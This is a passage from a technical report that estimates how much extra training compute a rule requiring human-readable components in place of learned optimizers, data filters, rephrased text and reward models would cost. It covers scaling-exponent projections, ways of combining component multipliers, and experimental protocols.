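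The missing figure for open-ended answers may matter little for total compute. DeepSeek used its preference-based rewards for only 400 steps. If each step took as much compute as a step of R1-Zero's training, the 400 steps took about 0.14% of pretraining compute. A readable replacement that needed ten times as many steps would add only about 1.3%, though the share would be larger for newer models that use more compute for reinforcement learning. The bigger risk is that training with the readable replacement would produce a worse assistant, however many steps it ran.

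## Projecting a multiplier to larger training runs

The component taxes so far come from training runs much smaller than Olmo 3's. The largest models in Apple's study of data filters used 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of Olmo 3's 10^24, and the best test of a learned optimizer only went up to 1.3 billion weights. Applying these results to a large run therefore requires an assumption about whether the multiplier grows, stays the same or shrinks as compute increases.

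### Better coefficients and better exponents

A new method can improve on an old one in two ways under the scaling law L = E + A × C^(−α). It can lower the coefficient A or raise the exponent α. To find the multiplier, set the two losses equal. By definition, the new method needs compute C / f to match the old method at C, so if both have the same E,

A_old × C^(−α_old) = A_new × (C / f)^(−α_new)

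and solving for f gives

f(C) = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α_new) × C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the multiplier is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the multiplier grows with compute. If it has the smaller one, the multiplier shrinks, and with enough compute the old method performs better.

Small differences in the exponent add up over a long projection. The table shows the factor by which the multiplier changes as compute increases.

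| New exponent | 10 times the compute | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| 5% better | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.93 |
| 5% worse | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

A 5% better scaling exponent nearly doubles the multiplier over six orders of magnitude of compute, but it is hard to detect in small runs. Suppose two methods reach the same loss at 10^16 FLOP on the curve from the earlier worked example, and one has a 5% better exponent. At 10^17 FLOP, its loss would be only 0.024 lower. Wen and colleagues got a larger improvement just by retuning AdamW, so slightly uneven tuning could hide the difference or create a false one.

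Trends in loss are also easy to misread. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss gap between two models shrinks towards zero as both get more compute, even if one always gets far more than the other. The same thing happens with a constant multiplier, as the earlier worked example showed, so a gain can seem to fade while it still saves the same share of compute. Experimenters should therefore convert each result to a multiplier before looking for a trend.

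### The Transformer's growing lead

The best-documented change in exponent came when language models moved from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million weights alongside the Transformers used in the earlier worked example. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design, trying eight values at each of 11 sizes in short runs and then fitting a curve through the best ones. They used one-layer LSTMs because these performed better than two-layer ones.

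The LSTMs had an exponent of 0.067 and the Transformers 0.093. With these values, the formula above makes f proportional to C^0.28, so the Transformer's multiplier almost doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The team extrapolates the multiplier to about 77 at the compute budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared.

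Later improvements to the Transformer changed the exponent much less. The team built a "retro" Transformer by undoing four of them: the activation function, the normalization, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule. Its exponent was 0.089, which the team calls nearly identical to 0.093. That is fair over the range it tested, but the difference would raise the multiplier by a factor of 1.8 over a millionfold increase in compute. The experiments are too small to show whether the difference is real or comes from tuning.

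A comparison of optimizers gave a similar result. On a model of 3.6 million weights, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest standard optimizer, needed 1.67 times as much compute as AdamW. When the team trained Transformers of several sizes with each optimizer, the two curves had almost the same slope, which suggests a constant multiplier. But the SGD runs were unstable, and the team found it nearly impossible to scale them with batches larger than 128, so the comparison is weak evidence about large runs.

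A rapidly growing multiplier also depends on which method's budget is the starting point. The team uses 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as a typical 2023 budget. According to its fitted curves, a retro Transformer would need about 230 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with that budget, while an LSTM would need about 1,400 times that budget to match a retro Transformer trained with it. Both figures are correct, but the second applies to a far larger LSTM.

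### A gain that disappears before it grows

A multiplier can also change direction. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more text. It put most of any increase into the model, whose size grew as C^0.73 while the text grew as C^0.27. The Chinchilla law of 2022 instead has the two grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the Chinchilla law is right and derive a formula for the compute a developer saves by switching to it, which gives these multipliers:

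| Compute used under Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Multiplier from switching |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6 |
| 10^18 | 1.1 |
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

An experimenter who stopped at 10^19 FLOP would see the gain shrink to zero and might reasonably abandon the new rule. But at 10^22 FLOP, a model trained under Kaplan's rule sees only about one token per weight, and switching to the new rule saves a lot of compute.

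Kaplan's rule was itself an inaccurate projection from small runs. Later studies traced the error to the small size of the models, leaving some of their weights out of the count, and using a warm-up period of the same length in every run.

The historical size of this gain is uncertain because nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan's rule. In their 2024 study of published results, Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 2 to 4 times for the largest models of the time, well below the last figure in the table.

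### How far an extrapolation can move

Gundlach and colleagues estimate from these results that algorithms improved training efficiency by a factor of 3,360 between 2012 and 2023. The move from LSTMs to Transformers under Kaplan's rule contributes a factor of 352, the switch to the Chinchilla rule 3.7, and everything else 2.6. The estimate is for a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 65,000 times the compute of the team's largest Transformer run. The points used to fit the Transformer's exponent cover only about a twentyfold range of compute.

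The team tested how much the total depends on the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by making that gap 25% smaller or larger. If the altered curve still passes through the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. If the team changes the exponent but not the coefficient A, the total ranges from 17 to 2.16 million. This wider range exaggerates the uncertainty, because changing only the exponent shifts the curve away from losses the team had already measured. Even the narrower range spans a factor of 74.

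The reported error margins on the exponents are at most 0.001, while a quarter of the gap is about 0.0065. Those margins measure only how closely the points follow the curve. The team expects tuning, the assumed irreducible loss and the choice of text to matter more, and found little published work on scaling LSTMs to check its settings against. A projection that reports only the fitting error will therefore look much more certain than it is.

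The range should be narrower for a learned component, because replacing it probably changes the exponent less than replacing a Transformer with an LSTM does. Suppose the working multiplier of 1.8 for learned data filters holds at 6 × 10^21 FLOP. If filtered text gives an exponent 5% worse than text chosen by rules, the multiplier at 10^24 FLOP would be 1.4. If the exponent is 5% better, the multiplier would be 2.3. The 5% is only an illustration, since the true difference is unknown.

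### Do new methods usually change the exponent?

If exponents rarely change, a constant multiplier is a sensible default. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that general features of current networks determine the exponents. For example, they say loss falls with the one-third power of training time because of the softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. If they are right, better data or a modified architecture would normally change only the coefficients. However, theirs is a position paper, and the LSTM results show that a large enough design change can alter the exponent.

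Theoretical work on optimizers conflicts. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) finds that loss under SGD falls with the one-third power of training time, while no single exponent describes the curves for Adam. But with both optimizers, the best achievable loss improves at the same rate as the amount of text grows. If so, a better optimizer would speed up learning at each step without changing the rate at which extra text lowers the loss.

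*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) reports the opposite for random-feature regression, a simplified model that theorists use to study scaling. On data with statistics resembling those of natural language, the exponent for model size was 0.12 with ordinary gradient descent and 0.31 with the natural gradient, which adjusts each step based on how weights interact. The paper leaves open whether this carries over to language models and mentions recent evidence that the advantage may weaken with scale. Even if it does carry over, a readable pipeline could use the natural gradient too, because it is a formula.

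Historical data doesn't settle the question either. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of their model of past progress. Their preferred version, with fixed exponents, explained about 91% of the variation in held-out results, but versions with different or changing exponents typically explained 88 to 91%. In the preferred version, the Transformer's multiplier barely grows, from 6.6 for a budget of 10^22 FLOP to 7.2 for 10^25. This doesn't contradict the LSTM experiments, because the model uses the same exponents for both designs and so could hardly have shown a growing lead. The later capability index from Ho and colleagues can't answer the question, because it assumes that better methods leave the return on extra compute unchanged.

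Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found gains that grow with compute partly because they were looking for them. Developers' budgets were rising, so they had a reason to look for methods that help more in large runs, and they had the compute to test them. If budgets stopped rising, researchers might instead find methods that make better use of small runs.

Meta-training a learned component usually takes too much compute to do with large models, so the process favours whatever works in small ones. Developers can test a hand-written rule directly in large runs and discard it if it fails. If Cunningham and colleagues are right, learned components should tend to perform worse relative to readable ones as runs grow, at least until someone meta-trains them on larger models. The optimizer results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

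Whether the multiplier grows or shrinks with scale also matters for enforcing a readability rule. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that a gain that grows with compute becomes harder to overlook, since even a poor implementation eventually beats the older method. If a learned component's advantage grows this way, the largest developers would have the strongest reason to break the rule, and a regulator who measured the multiplier only in small runs would underestimate it.

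### The trend for each learned component

A learned component and its readable replacement can both improve rapidly against an old baseline while the ratio between them stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues give an example using mixture-of-experts models, Transformers that use only some of their weights for each token. As budgets grow, the efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, if their advantage over ordinary Transformers is a constant factor of 2. For the same reason, the trend in a component tax depends on only two exponents:

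tax(C) is proportional to C^(1 − α_readable/α_learned)

**Optimizers.** The trend is downwards, since ELO-Celo2 beat Muon on small language models and lost to it at 1.3 billion weights. One likely cause is that large runs take a learned rule outside the conditions of its meta-training. AdamW divides its averaged gradient by √v, so making every gradient ten times larger would barely change that part of the step. The algebra guarantees this for a model of any size, but a learned rule has no such guarantee unless its designers build one in. In a longer run, the inputs that encode the number of steps can take values that never occurred in meta-training, and a wider model can produce unfamiliar combinations of gradients and averages. The network still outputs a step, but its meta-training doesn't ensure that the step is sensible. The loss may rise suddenly or fall more slowly than it should.

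A learned rule can work well right up to the edge of the range it was trained on, so small runs provide little evidence of whether it will fail in larger ones. Designers can reduce this problem by rescaling the network's output with a fixed formula, as Celo2 does, but then a human-readable formula replaces part of what the rule would have learned.

**Data filters.** The tax probably falls here too, as looser filters seem to suit larger runs. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought also cites, claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. A filter like DataRater has a further problem because it was trained to pick text that helps a model of 400 million weights. A much larger model may have already learned what that text teaches, and may be able to learn from difficult text that was useless to the small one. This failure is easy to miss because training remains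 stable and the finished model is only slightly worse than it could have been.

For model-written text, Kang and colleagues found that the multiplier followed one trend as models grew and a different trend as the amount of training text increased. Large runs increase both, so there is no good reason to project that the multiplier will rise or fall.

**Reward models.** No usable multiplier exists for open-ended answers, so there is no trend to project. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning with checkable answers likely works better at larger scales, though it calls the evidence inconclusive. If it does work better, a readable pipeline would benefit too, because ordinary programs can check those answers.

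For a run the size of Olmo 3's, these trends suggest the following under a strict readability rule:

| Component | Trend in the tax | Figure to use at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Learned optimizer | Falling | 1.0 |
| Learned data filter | Probably falling | 1.8, likely too high |
| Rephrased text | Unclear | 1.7, held constant |
| Distillation, smaller models | Falling towards 1 | No single figure |
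| Reward model, open-ended answers | Unknown | None |

### A protocol for projecting the tax

A better projection needs runs designed for the purpose. For a target of 10^24 FLOP, a reasonable plan would be:

1. Choose five budgets from 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP, each about 5.6 times the last.
2. At each budget, train one model with the learned component and one with its readable replacement. Tune both equally hard, and repeat some of the runs with new random seeds.
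3. Convert each pair of results to a component tax, then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the tax against the logarithm of compute.
4. Use the line to predict the tax at 10^22 FLOP, and write down the prediction before training both versions at that size.
5. If the measured tax falls outside the prediction's margin of error, don't use the line to project further. If it falls inside, refit the line to all six points and project to 10^24.

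The final runs would use about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP in total, or roughly 2% of a run the size of Olmo 3's. Tuning would add to that, possibly a lot.

The spread of the budgets matters more than their number. The next table assumes a straight-line true trend, five evenly spaced budgets, a standard error of 5% on each measured tax and a projection to 1,000 times the largest budget.

| Ratio of largest to smallest budget | 95% interval for the projected tax |
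|---|---|
| 10 | Divide or multiply by 1.53 |
| 100 | Divide or multiply by 1.28 |
| 1,000 | Divide or multiply by 1.20 |
| 10,000 | Divide or multiply by 1.17 |

Using ten budgets over the tenfold range would narrow the first interval only to a factor of 1.40. Spreading the original five budgets over a hundredfold range would narrow it more.

The held-out run in step 4 tests whether a straight line is a good description. In the plan above, if the line predicts a tax of 1.30 at 10^22 FLOP, the measured value should fall between about 1.12 and 1.50. The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla saving would have failed this kind of test. A line through its multipliers from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP predicts 0.65 at 10^20, but the formula gives 1.2.

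The held-out run should also take the learned component beyond its meta-training in the same ways the real run would. Compute alone doesn't ensure this, because a wide model trained briefly can use as much compute as a narrow one trained for a long time. For an optimizer, the held-out run should use both a wider model and more steps than meta-training did. For a filter, it should use a much larger model than the one used to train the filter.

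Fitting a complete scaling law to each method can be unreliable. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) reports that separate fits for each optimizer left the constants poorly determined. It proposes using the same exponents for every optimizer and giving each optimizer two efficiency factors, one that multiplies the model's size and one that multiplies the amount of text. Since compute is proportional to size times text, the compute multiplier is the product of the two factors. For example, factors of 1.1 and 1.2 give a multiplier of 1.32.

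The shared fit is more stable, but it assumes that the multiplier is the same at every scale, so it can't be used to test that assumption. An experimenter should fit both versions and compare their predictions for the held-out run. If they predict it about equally well, the constant multiplier is the better central estimate, and the reported interval should be wide enough to include the projection from the fit that lets the multiplier change.

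## Combining multipliers across a pipeline

Each multiplier so far covers one component. The usual way to combine them is to multiply them together. If a readable optimizer needs 1.1 times the compute and readable filtering rules need 1.5 times, a pipeline with both should need 1.65 times. This is correct only if each component's multiplier stays the same regardless of what else is in the pipeline.

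Small errors in the assumption that multipliers are independent compound quickly when there are many components. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that leading AI companies regularly find improvements with multipliers of about 1.2. Ten of these would multiply to about 6.2. If each were worth only 1.1 when combined with the others, the total would be about 2.6.

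### Four changes to the Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption on a modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights. They undid one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The model needed 1.17 times the compute with an older activation function, 1.44 times with an older position encoding, and 1.87 times with the normalization step moved back to its original place. Undoing the change to the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference to the compute needed.

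Multiplying the separate figures predicts that the "retro" Transformer, which undoes all four improvements, would need 3.55 times the compute of the modern one, but the measured factor was 1.33. When the move from LSTMs to Transformers is also included, the predicted factor is 21.7 and the measured factor is 7.9.

Dividing the second pair of figures by the first shows that the step from the LSTM to the retro Transformer multiplied both the prediction and the measurement by about 6, so both shortfalls come entirely from the same four changes.

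The team explains this with an analogy. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the modern car's other parts don't suit it. Similarly, an old normalization step might do badly in a modern network, because developers chose the network's other parts to work with the new step. Undoing one change at a time would then exaggerate the value of each, and multiplying those values would exaggerate the total. The team did not test this hypothesis separately. One test would be to add each improvement alone to the retro Transformer. If the hypothesis is right, most of them should help less there than the removal experiments suggest.

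The size of the shortfall is also uncertain. The 1.33 comes from comparing curves fitted to models of many sizes. Individual training curves instead gave a joint factor of 2.7 for the four changes and 5.9 for the full set. The single-change figures presumably came from individual curves too. If so, 2.7 is the fairer number to compare with 3.55, and multiplication still overstates the total, but by much less.

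### Recipes and text collections

In September 2026, Patel and Han published a larger test of how better training methods combine with better text. They picked a published training recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes, which start with GPT-2 and end with OLMo 2, differ in choices such as architecture, optimizer and learning-rate schedule. The text collections start with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and end with UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered.

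Crossing the seven recipes with the seven collections gives 49 combinations. Patel and Han trained models with budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, using one tokenizer throughout, and looked for the best model size at each budget. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

At 10^19 FLOP, the improvement in recipes gave a multiplier of 3.7 and the improvement in text gave 12.0. Patel and Han also scored all 49 combinations of recipe and text at about a third of that budget. Adding one number for the recipe and one for the text explained 88% of the variance in scores. They conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent.

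If the gains were fully independent in compute, the 2025 recipe with the 2025 text should have a multiplier of 3.7 × 12.0, or about 44, over the 2019 pair. Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, which comes to about 15 times over six years. They don't state this comparison themselves; it is arithmetic on their figures.

Noise probably doesn't explain the gap. The low ends of the two separate intervals multiply to 26, which is still above the joint interval's high end of 20. But these intervals cover only one standard deviation, and Patel and Han expect the true uncertainty in the recipe multipliers to be larger because they did little tuning beyond the learning rate.

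The two findings can both hold because one is about scores and the other is about compute. Suppose a model is a tenth of the way from the floor to the ceiling of the MMLU curve used earlier, and two changes each raise it by another tenth. Their effects on the score add, but their compute multipliers don't multiply. Each change alone is worth a multiplier of about 10, and the two together are worth about 49, not the 108 that multiplying the unrounded values would give. This is because the curve is flat near the floor, so matching the first few points takes a larger compute multiplier than matching the next few.

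The 88% is also an average over the whole grid, and most of the grid is far from the combination of the best recipe and the best text. The gains from the two could overlap there without changing the overall fit much. The remaining 12% includes both interactions and noise, which can't be separated because the grid has only one run per combination.

The joint figure of 15 is the more useful result for estimating the legibility tax, because the tax is a ratio of compute. But the figure comes from very small runs, the largest of which used a hundred-thousandth as much compute as a run the size of Olmo 3's.

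### When removing one part at a time hides the tax

Multiplication can also make the total too low. Suppose a plain pipeline needs 100 units of compute to reach some loss. Either of two learned filters alone reduces that to 60, but using both reduces it only to 57, because they mostly remove the same junk.

| Learned filters in the pipeline | Compute needed | Tax relative to using both |
|---|---|---|
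| Both | 57 | 1.00 |
| Only one | 60 | 1.05 |
| Neither | 100 | 1.75 |

An experimenter who removed one filter at a time would find a tax of 1.05 for each and predict 1.11 for removing both, but the real figure is 1.75. Someone could conclude from the two small taxes that readability takes almost no extra compute, when each was small only because the remaining filter still imposed most of the total tax.

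Measuring each filter by adding it alone to the plain pipeline would give the opposite error. Each filter would have a multiplier of 1.67, and the product would be 2.78, well above 1.75. So the direction of the error depends on both how the components interact and how the experimenter measured them.

| How the two components interact | Product of gains from adding each alone | Product of losses from removing each alone |
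|---|---|---|
| They do the same job | Too high | Too low |
| They work best together | Too low | Too high |

The four changes to the Transformer fit the bottom right cell if the Model T explanation is correct. Most of the component taxes for data come from the middle column, because the experimenters added a learned filter or a rewriting model to text that written rules had already cleaned. Filters and rewriting models probably overlap, since both make up for messy web pages, so multiplying their taxes would overstate the total. But the overlap is only partial, since DatologyAI found that rewriting still helped on text its own filters had already selected.

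### Measuring the joint tax

The most reliable method is to replace everything at once, which requires no rule for combining multipliers. The developer trains one series of models with all the learned components and another with all the readable replacements, fits a curve to each, and reads off the ratio. The plan at the end of the previous section would take the same compute for a whole pipeline as for one component, about 2% of a run the size of Olmo 3's before tuning.

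The readable pipeline needs tuning as a whole. If the developer keeps settings that suited the learned components, the comparison will repeat the Model T problem and overestimate the tax.

Replacing everything at once also captures effects too small to measure separately. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for an open-weight model, explains that the company ignored any change in compute efficiency below 5% because random variation between runs could produce it. Three component multipliers of 1.05 would each be hard to distinguish from that variation, but together they could produce a multiplier of 1.16.

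Reflection already does something similar for improvements. It tests each proposed change on a series of models of increasing size, then periodically bundles many changes and trains the next larger model with them. The bundle becomes the new baseline only if the result matches the projection. Reflection says this finds interactions between changes early, although it doesn't publish their sizes. A developer with such a system could test a readable pipeline by bundling the readable replacements instead of improvements.

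A joint test measures only the total tax. It doesn't show which component accounts for most of it, or whether exempting one component from the readability rule would help.

A factorial design answers those questions by training many combinations of learned and readable components. Three components give eight combinations, and training all eight at the budgets in the earlier plan would take about 9% of the compute of a run the size of Olmo 3's. Each extra component doubles the number of combinations. Khatri and colleagues combined eight design choices into one reinforcement-learning recipe and tested each choice by leaving it out of a 16,000 GPU-hour run. Running all 256 combinations at that length would have taken about 4.1 million GPU-hours, ten times the compute of their whole study.

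Experimenters can test a balanced subset of the combinations instead of all of them. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to a small language model using 16 of the 32 combinations, each with two random seeds. The models used about 51.5 million weights per token and trained on 300 million tokens. The most useful changes were mixture-of-experts layers, the Muon optimizer and a hybrid design that replaced six of the eight attention layers with a running memory. An extra normalization step helped less.

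The reductions in loss mostly added up, though some changes helped less in combination and others helped more. Muon lowered the loss by about 0.063 without the hybrid design but only 0.038 with it. The extra normalization lowered the loss by about 0.031 with mixture-of-experts layers and 0.008 without them. These four figures follow from Sengupta's averages if interactions among three or more changes are negligible. Small drops in loss are roughly proportional to the logarithm of the compute multiplier, so when the drops add, the multipliers multiply.

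The fifth change, a gate on the output of each attention layer, shows that a standalone test can mislead. It lowered the loss by 0.019 in one run when added alone to the baseline, but made no clear difference on average across the 16 combinations. Multiplying the standalone gains together would have included its full gain from that one run.

Repeating the runs showed that a standard statistical method, applied to a single set of runs, had estimated the noise at nearly six times its measured size, enough to hide the benefit of the extra normalization. Making more comparisons also produces more false positives. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) tested four features of a document-search system and the eleven interactions among them. One interaction stood out, about as many as chance would produce.

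Running only half the combinations makes some interactions indistinguishable from others. In Sengupta's design, the overlap between Muon and the hybrid can't be told apart from a three-way interaction among the other changes. A half design can also leave out a combination that matters. In a test described in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026), the experimenters ran eight of the 16 combinations of four parts, then had to add the one they expected to be best. For the legibility tax, the essential combinations are the all-learned and all-readable pipelines. With five components, a half design like Sengupta's contains only one of these, so the experimenter should add the other.

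The next option is to average over the orders in which components can be removed, which gives what game theorists call a Shapley value. The experimenter removes the components one at a time, records how much each removal multiplies the compute, and repeats this in different orders. Each component's share is the geometric mean of its factors over all the orders. In the example with two filters, whichever filter is removed first has a factor of 1.05 and the other has a factor of 1.67. Each filter's share is therefore 1.32, and the two shares multiply to the correct total of 1.75.

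An exact Shapley value needs every combination, so it takes as many runs as a full factorial design. Sampling a few orders takes fewer runs but makes the shares less certain. A regulator who used the equal shares of 1.32 to predict the effect of a single exemption would also underestimate it. Letting the developer keep one of the two filters would reduce the compute from 100 to 60, a factor of 1.67, and letting it keep both would save only another 5%.

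### Discounting the product

A developer who has only separate taxes can multiply them and then shrink the result. The discount comes from experiments that measured both the separate gains and the joint gain:

k = ln(joint gain) ÷ ln(product of separate gains)

total tax = (product of component taxes)^k

If k is 1, the gains multiply perfectly, and smaller values mean that more of the predicted gain disappears. Suppose three components have taxes of 1.1, 1.5 and 1.3, which multiply to 2.15. The published tests give these totals:

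| Source of the discount | Product | Joint gain | k | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four changes to the Transformer | 3.55 | 1.33 | 0.23 | 1.19 |
| The same changes plus the move from LSTMs | 21.7 | 7.9 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Recipes and text collections | 44 | 15 | 0.71 | 1.72 |

The first total is not credible, because it is lower than the 1.5 for one of the components alone. A developer who has to replace only that component could also use readable versions of the others, so replacing everything can't take less compute than replacing that one, provided that the developer tuned each pipeline properly. The largest component tax is therefore a floor for the total. If a discounted total falls below the floor, either the discount is too strong or the experimenter overstated the largest tax, perhaps by swapping out the component without retuning the rest.

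With the joint factors from individual training curves, the first two values of k become 0.78 and 0.58, and the totals become 1.82 and 1.55. Both totals are above the floor, and the total of 1.72 from the recipes and text collections lies between them. For this example, a central estimate of 1.7 with a range of 1.5 to 2.15 is reasonable. The upper limit would be too low if the component taxes came from removing one overlapping part at a time.

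Developers can't assume that any of these values of k will hold for other pipelines. The value rose from 0.23 to 0.67 in the second test only because that test included a large gain that combined normally with the rest. Adding another independent improvement would raise k again without changing how the four Transformer changes interact.

It also matters whether experimenters measured the gains by removing changes or adding them. Gundlach and colleagues removed each of the four changes from a modern model, while most component taxes for data come from adding something to a readable baseline. If the Model T explanation is right, multiplying gains measured by adding changes would give too low a total, and discounting that total would make the error worse. The 0.71 is probably a better guide for data components, because Patel and Han appear to have measured their gains by adding changes to the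 2019 baseline. But it covers only one pair of changes, and nobody has published a test of how a learned filter, a rewriting model and a learned optimizer combine.

Earlier forecasters had even less to go on. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, used data up to October 2023 to estimate the combined effect of techniques such as prompting, tool use and fine-tuning. They ranked the multipliers for five groups of techniques from largest to smallest and shrank each one more than the last:

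total = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × …

Each exponent is 0.6 times the previous one. The 0.6 was an admittedly arbitrary guess, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 raised the estimate of yearly progress from a factor of 4 to 40. One pair of techniques seemed to combine slightly better than multiplication predicts. On one question-answering test, their joint multiplier was about 1,850, while the product of their separate multipliers was 1,600.

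The formula is now mainly of historical interest, but it usefully ensures that the total never falls below the largest single multiplier. For the three example taxes, it gives a total of 1.82.

### Components that affect only one stage

A reward model saves compute only in reinforcement learning. If a stage takes a share s of the compute in the pipeline without the component, and the component has a multiplier of m within that stage, then

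whole-pipeline multiplier = 1 / (1 − s + s/m)

For example, if reinforcement learning takes half the compute and a learned reward halves what that stage needs, the whole-pipeline multiplier is 1 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 1.33. Even if the learned reward eliminated that stage's compute, the multiplier would be only 2.

The share has to come from the right pipeline. Published shares usually describe the pipeline a developer actually used, with its learned components in place. In that case the calculation is

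whole-pipeline tax = 1 − s + s × t

where t is the component tax within the stage. Both formulas give the same answer as long as each uses its own share. Putting a share from the unrestricted pipeline into the first formula makes the tax too low.

Reinforcement learning's share of training compute differs enormously between models. It was only a few percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For Beam, Reflection used 10,500 GPUs for four weeks of reinforcement learning and 6,144 GPUs of the same type for less than four weeks of pretraining. Reinforcement learning therefore took at least 63% of the GPU time in those two stages, and doubling it would multiply the total for both stages by at least 1.63. Its share of FLOP is probably lower, because chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training on it.

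When several components act in the same stage, the developer should combine their taxes within that stage before weighting the stages by their share of compute. Suppose pretraining takes 90% of the compute and has a combined tax of 1.67, and reinforcement learning takes 10% and has a tax of 2. The total tax is 0.9 × 1.67 + 0.1 × 2, or 1.70. Multiplying the two taxes would give 3.34, almost twice the correct figure.

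This weighting assumes that each stage must reach the same result as before. A developer could instead move compute between stages, since extra pretraining can make up for some of the harm from a weaker reward rule. If that took less compute than extending reinforcement learning, the weighted sum would overstate the tax.

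## The total cost as a range, and what it means in time

No developer or research group appears to have published an estimate of the whole legibility tax. The totals below are calculations from the component taxes in the earlier sections, not findings. They apply to a developer's largest model, trained with about 10^24 FLOP, the size of the Olmo 3 run.

### The inputs

Each entry in the two rule columns gives low, middle and high estimates of the tax. The comparator is the readable method that the learned component had to outperform.

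| Component | Strict rule | Lenient rule | Largest test | Comparator | Trend with scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned optimizer | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.1 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.1 | 1.3 billion weights | Strong: tuned Muon | Falling |
| Learned data filter | 1.0 / 1.8 / 3.1 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.6 | 6 × 10^21 FLOP | Fair: rules written for general cleaning | Probably falling |
| Rephrased text | 1.0 / 1.7 / 3.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.3 billion weights | Fair: C4's written rules | Unclear |
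| Distillation, largest model | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 12.6 billion weights | Strong: ordinary training | None expected |
| Learned reinforcement-learning rule | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 | Games only | None for language models | Unknown |

The lenient rule's high figure of 1.6 for data filters applies if no neural network may choose the classifier's training examples.

The strict total depends almost entirely on the figures for the filter and the rephrased text, which have the weakest evidence. The optimizer figures are much better supported, but they hardly affect the total.

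Reward models are missing from the table because they act after pretraining and nobody has measured their tax for open-ended answers.

### Pretraining totals under each rule

The full product assumes the components don't overlap. The discounted total is that product raised to the power 0.71, the value from the test that combined training recipes with text collections. The discounted total can't fall below the largest single tax.

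| Rule | Calculation | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Full product | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Lenient | Discounted | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Strict | Full product | 1.0 | 3.1 | 10.2 |
| Strict | Discounted | 1.0 | 2.2 | 5.2 |

A lenient rule would probably add little or nothing to pretraining compute. Under a strict rule, the best single figure is 2.2, within a range of 1 to 10.

The ends of the strict range are unlikely. The total is 1.0 only if word statistics can replace learned filters and the benefit of rephrasing disappears in large models. It reaches 10 only if nobody improves on today's written rules, rephrasing keeps its full threefold benefit, and the two gains don't overlap. If every value between a component's limits is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, and the filter and rephrasing taxes are independent, then with the same discount 80% of the totals fall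 between about 1.5 and 3.4. If the two taxes rise and fall together, that interval widens to about 1.2 to 4.2.

Estimates of the gains from better data since 2019 offer a rough check on the high figures for filters and rephrasing, which multiply to 9.3. Patel and Han found, in very small runs, that the improvement in public text collections between 2019 and 2025 had a multiplier of 12. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post by a self-described non-expert, guesses 8 for the step from GPT-2's training text to the text behind nanochat. For 9.3 to be right, learned components would have to account for nearly all of the progress in data, leaving almost nothing for improvements in written rules, text extraction and collection size. That seems implausible, although neither estimate fully covers model-written text.

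The totals could be too low for a developer's smaller models, which often learn from a larger teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. The implied factor of about 33 is not a component tax, because it excludes the teacher's compute and doesn't show what an ordinary model of DistilBERT's size could have achieved.

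### Which input moves the total most

The next table starts from the discounted strict total of 2.2 and changes one input at a time, leaving the others at their middle values.

| Input | Change | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|
| Ability that the model must match | Physical common sense (PIQA) to exam knowledge (MMLU) | 1.7 to 7.9 |
| Readability rule | Lenient to strict | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| Data filter tax | 1.0 to 3.1 | 1.7 to 3.3 |
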